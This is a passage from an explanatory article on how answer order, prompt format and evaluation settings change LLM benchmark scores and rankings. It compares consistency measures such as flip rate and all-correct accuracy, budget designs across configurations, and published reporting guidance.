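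Larger models flip less often, but only up to a point. In the Qwen family, the average flip rate falls from 62% for the smallest model to 31% for the largest. In the InternVL family, the 14-billion-parameter model flips on 38% of items and the 38-billion-parameter model on 39%.

The most capable model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, still flips on 13.4% of items. Some of these flips are noise, since some of its answers also changed in the same-order control, where the prompt stayed the same. But even a small order effect matters at the top of a ranking. If two models are one percentage point apart on 1,000 items, a net change of 11 answers would reverse their ranking.

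Whether a strong model flips also depends on the task. When one tool clearly fitted the request, reordering the tool descriptions never changed Gemini-Pro's or Gemini-Flash's choice in 200 combinations of model and item. On a harder set of tool requests, the two models flipped on 52% and 55% of the items. A higher reasoning limit helped on difficult questions. Raising Gemini-Pro's limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 reasoning tokens cut its flip rate on MedXpertQA from 41% to 28%, but left it at 11% on MMLU-Pro. Asking the models to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering helped less reliably. On MedXpertQA, it lowered Gemini-Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% but raised Gemini-Flash's from 26% to 30%.

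Parupudi concludes the opposite, that instability is "not a symptom of being a weak model". The top model in the reference configuration, gemma4-31b, has the widest range of scores across the 26 configurations, at 58 points. Two of the three weakest models, mixtral-8x7b and llama3.1-8b, have the narrowest ranges, at about 19 points. Across all 12 models, those with higher accuracy in the reference configuration tend to have wider ranges (Spearman correlation of about 0.7).

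This correlation is misleading too, because a strong model can drop further before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. A fairer comparison divides each model's range by the distance from its best score to 25%. By this measure, the four Gemma models lose 91% to 94% of that distance, although they rank first, third, fifth and ninth. The other eight lose 44% to 76%, with no clear link to rank. A model's family and the way its answers fit the scoring method matter more here than its ability.

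FACET-PROBE changes only the order of the inputs, while Parupudi's widest ranges also include changes of prompt format and scoring. When only the option order changes, Parupudi's results agree with FACET-PROBE's in showing that strong models are steadier. Of the answers that gemma4-31b gets right in the reference configuration, 91% stay right in all six option orders, compared with about 80% for the average model. But strong models can still do badly under a prompt format or scoring method that doesn't suit them.

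### Do the findings still hold for newer models?

If order effects are partly due to model weakness, they should shrink as models improve. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend over time for each claim and counted the claim as expired if the effect predicted for a September 2026 model was at most a fifth of the original. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

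One of the expired claims, that models have trouble finding facts in the middle of a long prompt, is directly about input order. The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot infer "B is A", has weakened but not expired, and so has the related claim that models struggle with questions that require two linked facts. These two claims are only indirect evidence about input order because they concern how models connect facts, not how a prompt arranges them. AI judges' tendency to prefer their own writing is stronger in newer models, which is a reason for caution when a judge replaces a rigid scoring program.

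These results make older experiments a poor guide to the size of order effects today. For example, Chen and colleagues' experiments on logic problems and Steging and colleagues' experiments on testimony puzzles tested models from 2024 or earlier. But the more recent FACET-PROBE and TKFQA still find that answers or scores change with the order.

Rankings can still reverse after a claim has expired, because differences between models are enough to reverse them. Queen and Zou classify the general trend, and they note that an effect can remain strong in individual models.

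## How can consistency be scored together with accuracy?

Evaluators can report accuracy and consistency together by publishing two numbers from the same test. These are a model's mean accuracy over all configurations and its all-correct accuracy, which is the share of items it gets right in every configuration. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Mean accuracy doesn't show whether a model gets the same items right each time, and all-correct accuracy doesn't distinguish items it sometimes gets right from items it always gets wrong.

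### Five measures, five items

Suppose a model answers N items in each of K configurations. Let xᵢₖ be 1 if it gets item i right in configuration k, and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy in configuration k, aₖ, is the average of xᵢₖ over the items, and ā is the average of aₖ over the configurations.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | ā = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ | every right answer, in any configuration |
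| Worst-configuration accuracy | minₖ aₖ | a good score in the least favourable configuration |
| All-correct accuracy | share of items with xᵢₖ = 1 for every k | items that are right every time |
| Standard deviation | √[(1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)²] | (if low) similar scores in every configuration |
| Flip rate | share of items with at least two different answers | (if low) the same answer every time, right or wrong |

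Two hypothetical models answer five items in three orders. Model A gets items 1, 2 and 3 right in every order. It gets items 4 and 5 wrong in every order, repeating the same wrong answer to each. Model B gets each item right in two of the three orders. It misses items 1 and 4 in the first order, items 2 and 5 in the second, and item 3 in the third.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 60% | 67% |
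| Worst-configuration accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| All-correct accuracy | 60% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 9.4 points |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% |

B has higher mean accuracy than A but lower all-correct accuracy. If B had made all five of its errors in the third order, its worst-configuration accuracy would be 0% and its standard deviation 47 points, but its mean accuracy, all-correct accuracy and flip rate would be the same. Worst-configuration accuracy and standard deviation depend on whether errors are concentrated in one order, while all-correct accuracy and flip rate depend on whether they fall on the same items.

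Model B would score 0% if it had to answer correctly in all three orders, but 100% by majority vote. This difference matters because papers use similar names for very different rules. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), "consistent accuracy" requires a right answer in both orders when the model acts as a judge, but only a correct majority over 24 orders when it answers multiple-choice questions.

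### Consistently wrong

Each item belongs to one of three groups. The model is right every time, gives the same wrong answer every time, or changes its answer. Therefore

flip rate = 1 − all-correct accuracy − share of items with the same wrong answer every time.

A model can lower its flip rate by repeating its mistakes. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) give the clearest example in *SCORE*, an evaluation framework from Nvidia that reports accuracy and consistency separately. They tested nine open models on MMLU-Pro, AGIEval (questions from standardised exams) and MATH. They used ten different prompts, moved the correct option to each position in turn, and ran one prompt five times with different random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. MATH has no options, so they skipped the position test for it.

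Their consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that agree, averaged over the items:

consistency rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [agreeing pairs of answers to item i] / [K(K − 1)/2].

This is gentler than the flip rate. If nine of ten answers to an item are the same, 36 of the 45 pairs agree and the item scores 80%, but it still counts as flipped. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, in per cent, with the lowest and highest accuracy in brackets:

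| Model | Accuracy, option orders | Consistency, option orders | Accuracy, repeated runs | Consistency, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 73.1 (70.5–75.3) | 83.1 | 72.7 (72.6–72.9) | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.0 (63.7–69.9) | 76.6 | 66.5 (65.6–67.1) | 74.8 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 66.4 (65.0–69.1) | 79.1 | 65.8 (65.3–66.0) | 76.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 64.0 (59.2–68.7) | 76.2 | 63.7 (63.7–64.0) | 86.9 |
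| Llama-3 70B | 57.5 (52.2–62.0) | 76.1 | 57.4 (57.2–57.6) | 79.8 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 52.0 (49.2–55.6) | 61.6 | 51.5 (51.4–51.9) | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.2 (41.1–51.6) | 59.6 | 45.1 (44.1–46.2) | 54.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.4 (38.5–52.2) | 65.9 | 44.6 (44.4–44.9) | 92.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40.8 (34.0–46.6) | 58.6 | 39.0 (35.8–40.9) | 47.2 |

Over repeated runs, Qwen2 7B is the most consistent of the nine models and the second least accurate. At most about 45% of its answer pairs can be two right answers, so it gave the same wrong answer twice in at least roughly 48% of pairs. Its consistency also falls to 65.9% when the answer options change position.

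The accuracy and consistency rankings differ on 13 of the 36 pairs of models in the repeated runs (Kendall's tau of 0.28), but on only 3 when the option order changes (0.83). Consistency still adds information in the second case, since Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3 70B are equally consistent although their mean accuracies are 9.5 points apart.

Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that a model that repeats its errors is arguably better than an equally accurate one that does not. Repeated errors are easier to predict, but asking the model again will not expose them. When Paruchuri and colleagues accepted answers from the Gemini models only if two attempts agreed, about 80% of items passed. Average accuracy was 64.8% for accepted answers and 62.9% for single answers, so more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

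### Changes that cancel

Llama-3.1 405B's accuracy varied by only 0.3 points over the five repeated runs, yet the model gave the same answer every time on just 73.4% of the questions. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, that means its answers changed on about 3,200 of them while its score stayed almost constant. Some changes were from one wrong answer to another, and the rest nearly cancelled out.

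Rewording questions can have the same effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, with random sampling turned off. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote was within half a point of its accuracy on the original wording. But on 16.5% of the questions, the majority verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the verdict on the original wording.

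A model's accuracy can also be similar across answer positions while its individual answers keep changing. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), reasoning reduced the standard deviation of a Llama model's accuracy across positions of the correct answer from 5.56 to 0.81, but reduced its flip rate only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The small standard deviations of some models on TKFQA therefore do not show that their answers were stable.

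If a model scores 80% in one order and 70% in another, at least 10% of its answers must have changed, so the flip rate can't be smaller than the gap between the best and worst scores.

Worst-configuration accuracy has a different weakness, because one unsuitable prompt can determine it. On both multiple-choice benchmarks in *SCORE*, the prompt requiring "only a single letter" lowered every model's accuracy far below its other scores. Nalbandyan and colleagues left this prompt out of most of their analysis to avoid exaggerating the variation. Leaving it out is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but a worst-case score means little if evaluators can drop the worst case after seeing the results.

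### Match the number of orders

Every extra order gives a model another chance to make a mistake, so all-correct accuracy can only fall, and flip rate can only rise, as evaluators add orders. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting an item right in each order, its all-correct accuracy across K orders is 0.95ᴷ. The same model, with no change in its reliability, would therefore score 90% with two orders, 74% with six and 26% with 26.

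The number of orders used can change which model scores higher. With one order, model B from the example leads model A by 67% to 60% on average. With two of the three orders, A leads by 60% to 33%, and with all three, A leads by 60% to 0%.

Evaluators who tested different numbers of orders can still compare results if they kept the answers to each item. When a model is right in c of n orders, the chance that k orders drawn from them are all right is

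C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For model B, c is 2 and n is 3, so with k = 2 the result is 1/3. Averaging over the items gives the all-correct accuracy to expect from k orders.

Paruchuri and colleagues advise comparing flip rates only when they come from the same number of orders. In their trial on medical questions, three orders revealed most, but not all, of the flips that six did. Unequal numbers can also be a problem within a single test. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that fail a check of meaning, so some questions can end up with more paraphrases than others, and those questions are harder to answer correctly in every version.

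The worst score also falls as more orders are tested. If a model's score varies from run to run by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest of six scores will average about 1.3 points below the mean, and the lowest of 26 about 2 points below. The consistency rate in *SCORE* avoids this problem because it averages over pairs, and adding orders doesn't systematically raise or lower an average.

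### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, combines repeated runs and changed questions in a single score. It contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that test the same skill with renamed objects, reordered clauses or a different layout. Unlike reordering the answer options, these changes may alter the correct answer.

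Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the scores for that prompt are:

- single-try accuracy (pass@1) = c/6
- at least one of four right (pass@4) = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)
- all four right (pass^4) = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

C(6, 4) is 15, so a prompt's pass^4 is 1 with six right answers, 1/3 with five, 1/15 with four and 0 with fewer. The family scores combine the four prompts j:

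family pass@4 = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pass@4ⱼ)

family pass^4 = Πⱼ pass^4ⱼ

The symbol Π means the four values are multiplied together. Family pass^4 is the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all right, and family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of them is. Kelly and colleagues call the difference the family reliability gap. Family pass^4 penalizes errors heavily, so a model with 23 right answers out of 24 scores only 1/3 for that family.

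The table lists the eight most reliable models and two from further down, each at its highest tested reasoning effort, with ranks among all 18 in brackets:

| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (1) | 92.4% (1) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (2) | 86.9% (2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (joint 3) | 85.8% (3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% (joint 3) | 83.4% (4) |
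| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (6) | 80.5% (5) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% (5) | 79.1% (6) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% (8) | 76.6% (7) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% (7) | 76.4% (8) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (12) | 63.0% (12) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% (18) | 18.6% (18) |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on single tries but average 85.8% when all 16 answers must be right. All five have a family pass@4 of 100%, so they can solve something in every family.

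Ranking models by reliability barely differs from ranking them by single-try accuracy. Only two of the 153 pairs of models reverse, and both are neighbours whose scores are within the margin of error. One pair is tied on single-try accuracy. How refusals and other missing answers are counted matters slightly more. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, and counting them as correct would reverse three neighbouring pairs in the reliability ranking.

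Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the family score. Much of the increase arises because any model's errors add up over 16 answers. If errors were independent, the family scores would be about 23% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Their actual scores are much higher because their errors are concentrated on a few prompts.

The rankings differ more among the 11 older models that Kelly and colleagues ran for comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 66.6% on single tries and Gemini 3 Flash scores 77.3%, but they are practically level on the family score, at 32.9% and 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 5's errors must be concentrated in fewer families.

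Changing the reasoning effort can reverse the order of the top models. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 86.8% to 74.3% on the family score, but at the highest setting it trails by 6.6 points. The two models reason by very different amounts at low effort, however, with Gemini 4 Neon using an average of 787 reasoning tokens and GPT-6.2 Astra using 14. Providers count these tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

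More reasoning helps mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Misreading an image accounts for about 73% of all wrong answers.

The family score reflects more than consistency. On average, about half of the points models lose come from prompts they got wrong in all six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra is almost perfectly steady on individual prompts, scoring 97.9% when one right answer in four is enough and 97.5% when all four must be right. Nearly all of its 7.6-point reliability gap therefore comes from prompts it consistently fails while solving others in the same family. Some variants may be harder than others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the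 family's 89 wrong answers.

The scores also don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group failed it at least once. They then removed a family if fewer than three of four people solved its original question. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining originals, but each person answered only once and nobody tried the variants, so there is no human family score for comparison.

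### One number or several?

Leaderboards sort by a single number, which makes it attractive to merge accuracy and consistency into one score. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, start with a measure that counts an item as correct if the model gets at least a share t of its variants right. At t = 1, this is all-correct accuracy. Plotting the result for every t from 0 to 1 gives a curve. Model A's curve is flat at 60%, while model B's stays at 100% up to t = 2/3 and then drops to zero, so which model wins depends on how much consistency the user requires.

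Cavalin and colleagues then reduce the curve to one index, CORE, by multiplying the area under it by the curve's similarity to the flat line a perfect model would produce. The area is simply mean accuracy. For example, an item answered correctly in two of three variants passes every threshold up to 2/3, so it contributes 2/3 to the average.

The similarity comes from dynamic time warping, a way of measuring the distance between two curves. Some versions of it add up the gaps between the curves, and others take the square root of the summed squares. For the two invented models, CORE is then:

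| Distance used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Root of summed squares | 0.36 | 0.28 |

CORE equals the square of mean accuracy and favours B when it uses the sum of gaps, but it favours A when it uses squared gaps. This choice, which few leaderboard readers would notice, determines how much consistency counts towards the score. Cavalin and colleagues themselves say that evaluators should still assess accuracy and consistency separately.

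Separate scores for accuracy and consistency also need careful interpretation, because weaker models flip more often. High accuracy limits how often a model can flip, but that only partly explains the link. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the Spearman correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.88 even where accuracy on four-option questions is 75% or less, too low to limit the flip rate. The link also holds when accuracy and flip rate are measured on different items. A weak model's high flip rate is therefore partly redundant with its accuracy, and flip rate is most informative when comparing models of similar accuracy.

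*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for AI agents, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These measures can help someone decide whether to deploy an agent, but twelve are too many for ranking models on one benchmark.

If a leaderboard must have one number, it should be easy to interpret and fit the intended use. Mean accuracy is the chance of a right answer when a user asks once, in a randomly chosen tested order. All-correct accuracy suits tasks where the answer must be right in every order, and majority accuracy suits products that ask the model several times and take a vote. Publishing mean accuracy, all-correct accuracy and flip rate, along with the number of orders, covers the first two uses but not voting. Subtracting all-correct accuracy and flip rate from 100% shows how often a model gives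 the same wrong answer in every order.

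## How should a benchmark test several configurations?

To test a model in several orders, evaluators first have to decide which orders leave the question the same. They then have to divide a limited budget between items and configurations, and publish enough detail for readers to see which models' leads hold across configurations.

### Which orders leave the question unchanged?

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) says that results should be averaged only over orders that preserve the task. A new order that changes the correct answer or the meaning of the question creates a different item. Reordering multiple-choice options usually preserves the task, except with options such as "all of the above", but reordering chronological events or the steps of a worked solution usually changes it.

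Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on one task where the order of the solved examples carried no information, and so should not have affected the predictions, and another where the model needed the order because the first example had a special meaning. They kept the prompt the same but restarted the position numbers in each example, which removed the information about which example came first. In the first task, this cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 and barely affected the predictions (the loss, where lower is better, rose from 0.62 to 0.64). In the second, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

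Questions that mention "the second image" fail the test too, so Paruchuri and colleagues removed them from FACET-PROBE. This removed only 5 of MedFrameQA's 200 items but left Mantis-Eval with just 18, too few to rank models because each answer is worth 5.6 points.

Benchmark builders can sometimes rewrite such an item instead. *PeRL* (2025), a training method, shuffles the images and changes the text to match, so "the second image" might become "the third image". A benchmark could do the same, but someone would have to check every rewrite, since a few faulty paraphrases reversed a ranking in Thomas and Thomas's study.

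A benchmark can also reorder inputs in a way that changes the correct answer. *Lost in Space?* (2026) uses questions about how the camera's viewpoint differs between two images, so swapping the images reverses the correct answer. Across 300 swaps, GPT-5 was the most consistent model, but it switched to the opposite answer only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test measures whether a model uses the order, so it needs a separate score from tests in which the order should not matter.

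Ranked and dated documents are harder to classify. Shuffling sales reports is safe if every report states its date, but if only their order shows which is newer, shuffling removes the information needed to find the latest figure. A search ranking also carries some information, because the first result is usually the most relevant. FACET-PROBE shuffles ranked documents anyway, on the principle that the same evidence should lead to the same answer.

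Chlon and colleagues more cautiously use only limited shuffles of search results. They tested two models on 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages each. Averaging a model's predictions over the shuffled orders lowered the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of order mattered about ten times as much for Qwen. A benchmark for search products could reasonably use limited shuffles, but full shuffles test more strictly whether a model reads all the evidence.

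Asking for the answer before the reasoning does not change the correct answer, but it removes the written steps that many models rely on. Evaluators should report this condition separately, because a loss as large as Qwen2.5-7B's 62 points would dominate any average over input orders. TKFQA's two directions of reasoning have different correct answers, so they are separate items rather than two orders of one item.

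Evaluators should also fix the list of configurations before they see any results. Otherwise, they could search for a configuration in which a favoured model wins. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang included only settings with a documented source, such as the default of a benchmark or harness, or a published study of prompts. They kept common defaults apart from less usual settings, such as a temperature of 0.7, and fixed the settings, the permitted combinations and the measure of reversals in advance. Their list still reflects their judgement, and they do not claim that it represents how people use models in general.

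### More items or more configurations?

The gap between two models in one configuration includes the difference between their interactions, the points that each gains or loses because that configuration suits it. If the interactions are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, then averaging over K randomly chosen configurations leaves the gap with a standard deviation of

SD from configurations = σ√(2/K).

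With an interaction of 2 points per model, the gap varies by about 2.8 points with one configuration and 1.2 points with six. Adding items does not reduce this variation, because the number of items does not appear in the formula. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by writing a score as the sum of true accuracy, the effect of the set-up and random error. More items average out the random error, but not the effect of a set-up that every item shares.

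Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another on average over all configurations. Even with unlimited items, an evaluator who draws one configuration at random will rank the wrong model first 24% of the time. With six configurations, the error rate falls to 4%.

The size of the interaction depends on what the evaluator changes. On TKFQA, the gap between o3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the six source orders, some of which is due to chance. The example's 2.8 points is therefore high for input order among strong models, but low for the changes in prompt format and scoring that Parupudi tested.

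The choice of items adds its own error. Suppose that two models are about equally good and that only one of them is right on 10% of the items. The gap then has a standard error of √(0.10/n) from the sampling of n items, or 1 point with 1,000 items. The table compares five ways to spend 6,000 answers per model, with all figures in points:

| Design | SD from configurations | SD from items | Combined |
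|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 items, all in one configuration | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 items, each in six configurations | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 300 items, each in 20 configurations | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 items, divided among six configurations | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 6,000 items, divided among 20 configurations | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two figures. For the designs that repeat items, the item column is an upper limit, because repetition also averages out some random changes in the answers.

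Dividing the items among many configurations gives the most precise estimate of the gap for a given number of answers. This advantage does not require 6,000 items, which few benchmarks have. An evaluator with 1,000 items could divide them among 20 configurations and collect 1,000 answers per model. The combined figure would be 1.2 points, less than half the figure for 6,000 items in one configuration, with a sixth as many answers.

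If there are only a few configurations, evaluators can test them all. Three sources have only six possible orders, so a benchmark like TKFQA can use all six and measure the average directly. The only remaining error then comes from the choice of items and the randomness in the model's answers.

Repeating an identical prompt does not reduce the interaction. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed budget between new items and repeated runs to get the narrowest confidence interval. If all the runs use one configuration, that interval can be very narrow and still leave out the effect of the configuration. An evaluator limited to six runs should therefore usually use a different configuration for each, and keep a smaller set of items for the same-order control.

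### Every combination, or a random one for each item?

Testing every item in every combination of settings gives the most information, because the evaluator can compare models, settings and individual answers. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing each of the 48 configurations of *SafetyRepro* with six option orders, for example, would make 288 configurations.

Instance-level randomization, the method of Li, Wu and colleagues, instead draws new settings for each item. One item might come with lettered options and three solved examples, and the next with numbered options and different examples. The evaluator repeats this a few times with new draws and averages the scores. A set-up that suits one model then affects only some items, and other set-ups tend to offset its effect.

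Li, Wu and colleagues varied the solved examples, task description, prompt format and option labels, using up to 100 items from each subset of four benchmarks. When these elements were fixed, a model's results on different items tended to rise and fall together. Randomizing them reduced the average correlation between items from 0.46 to 0.12 on HellaSwag and from 0.18 to 0.09 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

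Earlier methods needed about 6.5 runs to bring the standard deviation of a model's average score down to 2 points, while the new method needed about three. Part of this saving comes from varying several settings at once, since the 6.5 figure is for a method that varies only one. The experiments did not vary the order of the options or of the reasoning, although the new method would allow varying the order of the options without any change.

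To measure the effect on rankings, Li, Wu and colleagues calculate the probability that the observed order of two models is the opposite of the true one. If the true gap is δ, the scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B across set-ups, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

probability of a wrong order = Φ(−|δ| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which larger gaps would make errors more likely.) If two models react to every set-up in the same way, ρ is close to 1 and the order is rarely wrong. But Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B had a negative correlation, so sets of solved examples that helped one tended to hurt the other.

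Randomizing all four settings lowered the probability of ranking two models wrongly by 12% on MMLU-Pro, 24% on both HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, and 32% on Winogrande, averaged over pairs drawn from four models and a range of true gaps between them. The probability also fell in all 16 tests that varied one setting at a time. Randomization therefore makes wrong rankings less common, but they are still far from rare when two models are close.

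A benchmark can give each item one random configuration for the main ranking. All models must get the same configuration on the same item, because otherwise one model may get easier prompts. A single randomized run cannot show whether a model would have answered an item differently in another configuration, so the benchmark can also test a random subset of items in six orders to measure all-correct accuracy and flip rate.

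A third approach estimates the full spread of scores from a few runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs a model on only some combinations of prompt and item. It predicts the missing results using a statistical model with a fitted value for each prompt and each item. On MMLU, it could estimate the spread over 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. ReliableEval (2025) draws random prompt variants with the same meaning and estimates how many are needed for a reliable average and variance.

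These methods measure how much one model's score varies, but a ranking reversal depends on the gap between two models' scores. To rank the models, an evaluator has to estimate that gap by running both on the same prompts.

### What should evaluators publish?

A leaderboard can list each model's average score, its lowest and highest scores, and the number of configurations. For each pair of models next to each other in the ranking, it can also list the average lead and the number of configurations in which each model was ahead. On TKFQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads o3 by an average of 0.16 points, but each leads in some orders, so they should share first place.

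Groups of tied models can overlap. Model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A clearly beats C. Reporting a range of possible ranks for each model, such as "1 to 3", avoids having to decide which group B belongs to.

To reproduce a score, readers need the code, the exact prompts and the model's replies as well as the list of settings. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, including 300 items, no solved examples and no random sampling. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One reason is that the packages compare different strings. On TruthfulQA, for example, one scores the full answers and another only the letters.

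In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", to qualify their claims and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts. NIST also discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that the prompt format can introduce variation that the statistical analysis leaves out.

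In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of researchers argues that the draft does not go far enough because it treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want the draft to make repeated runs and reworded prompts basic requirements, and to have reports include how much the results vary on each task. The draft's use of the word "consider" does leave evaluators free to publish only an average.

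*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It tells evaluators to keep all inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every relevant setting. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

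Current practice is far from this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic item needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the temperature or the prompt template. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of this information and the developers supplied none. The database may miss settings that a developer described only in the text of a report, so the gaps could be smaller.

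Outside checks are also rare. In the audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Paruchuri and colleagues searched reports on commercial and open-weight models for flip rates across input orders and found none reported.

### Which question should the ranking answer?

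Evaluators disagree about which configurations to test, partly because they want to know different things. Some consider a single configuration fair because every model gets the same one. Others want each model to have the prompt that suits it best, and a company choosing a model may care only about its own prompts. Binette and Reiter borrow a term from clinical trials, the *estimand*, for the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. To define it, evaluators state the intended scope, the metric, how they collect and handle the data, and how they combine the results.

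They show why the scope matters with a benchmark on following format instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore scores higher overall if more than 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does if fewer are. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of questions, so a claim that one model is better at following formats is incomplete unless it specifies the mix.

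The same applies to configurations. Ash and Birch, two of the invented models from the beginning, score 84 and 80 in configuration 1 and 71 and 79 in configuration 2:

| Question | Calculation | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better with this exact set-up? | score in configuration 1 | 84 | 80 |
| Which model can do best after tuning? | highest score | 84 | 80 |
| Which model is better for someone who has not chosen a set-up? | average score | 77.5 | 79.5 |
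| Which model is better for a company that uses configuration 2? | score in configuration 2 | 71 | 79 |

A model that leads in every configuration wins on all four questions. For other pairs, the answer depends on which question the evaluator asks.

Testing every model in the same configuration makes the comparison easy to repeat, and it works well for tracking successive versions of a product that will keep using that configuration. However, the shared prompt can still suit one model better than another. A leaderboard that publishes only the result from configuration 1 should therefore claim only that Ash is better in configuration 1.

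Tuning the prompt for each model makes sense when the goal is to measure what a model is capable of. The International Network points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one. The Network recommends always scoring all models by the same rules, but lets the prompts differ when the goal is to find each model's best performance.

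The best score also depends on how many configurations someone tried. If the scores of ten equally good prompts differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3 points above the average. A developer who tries ten prompts would therefore gain about 3 points over a rival who tries one with an equally good model. Each model needs the same tuning budget, and the final score must come from items not used for tuning.

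The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test, but says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. On a 1,000-item benchmark, this leaves 200 to 300 items for the final test. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the full set. Methods that find a good prompt in few trials, such as the one in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026), can reduce the computation needed for tuning, but they don't make the final test more precise.

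Users can choose their prompt wording but often cannot choose the input order. In a search product, the retrieval system orders the documents, and the order changes from one request to the next. The score in the best order then reflects a setup that users cannot choose. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports both the best and the average score over several prompts, so readers can use whichever fits their case.

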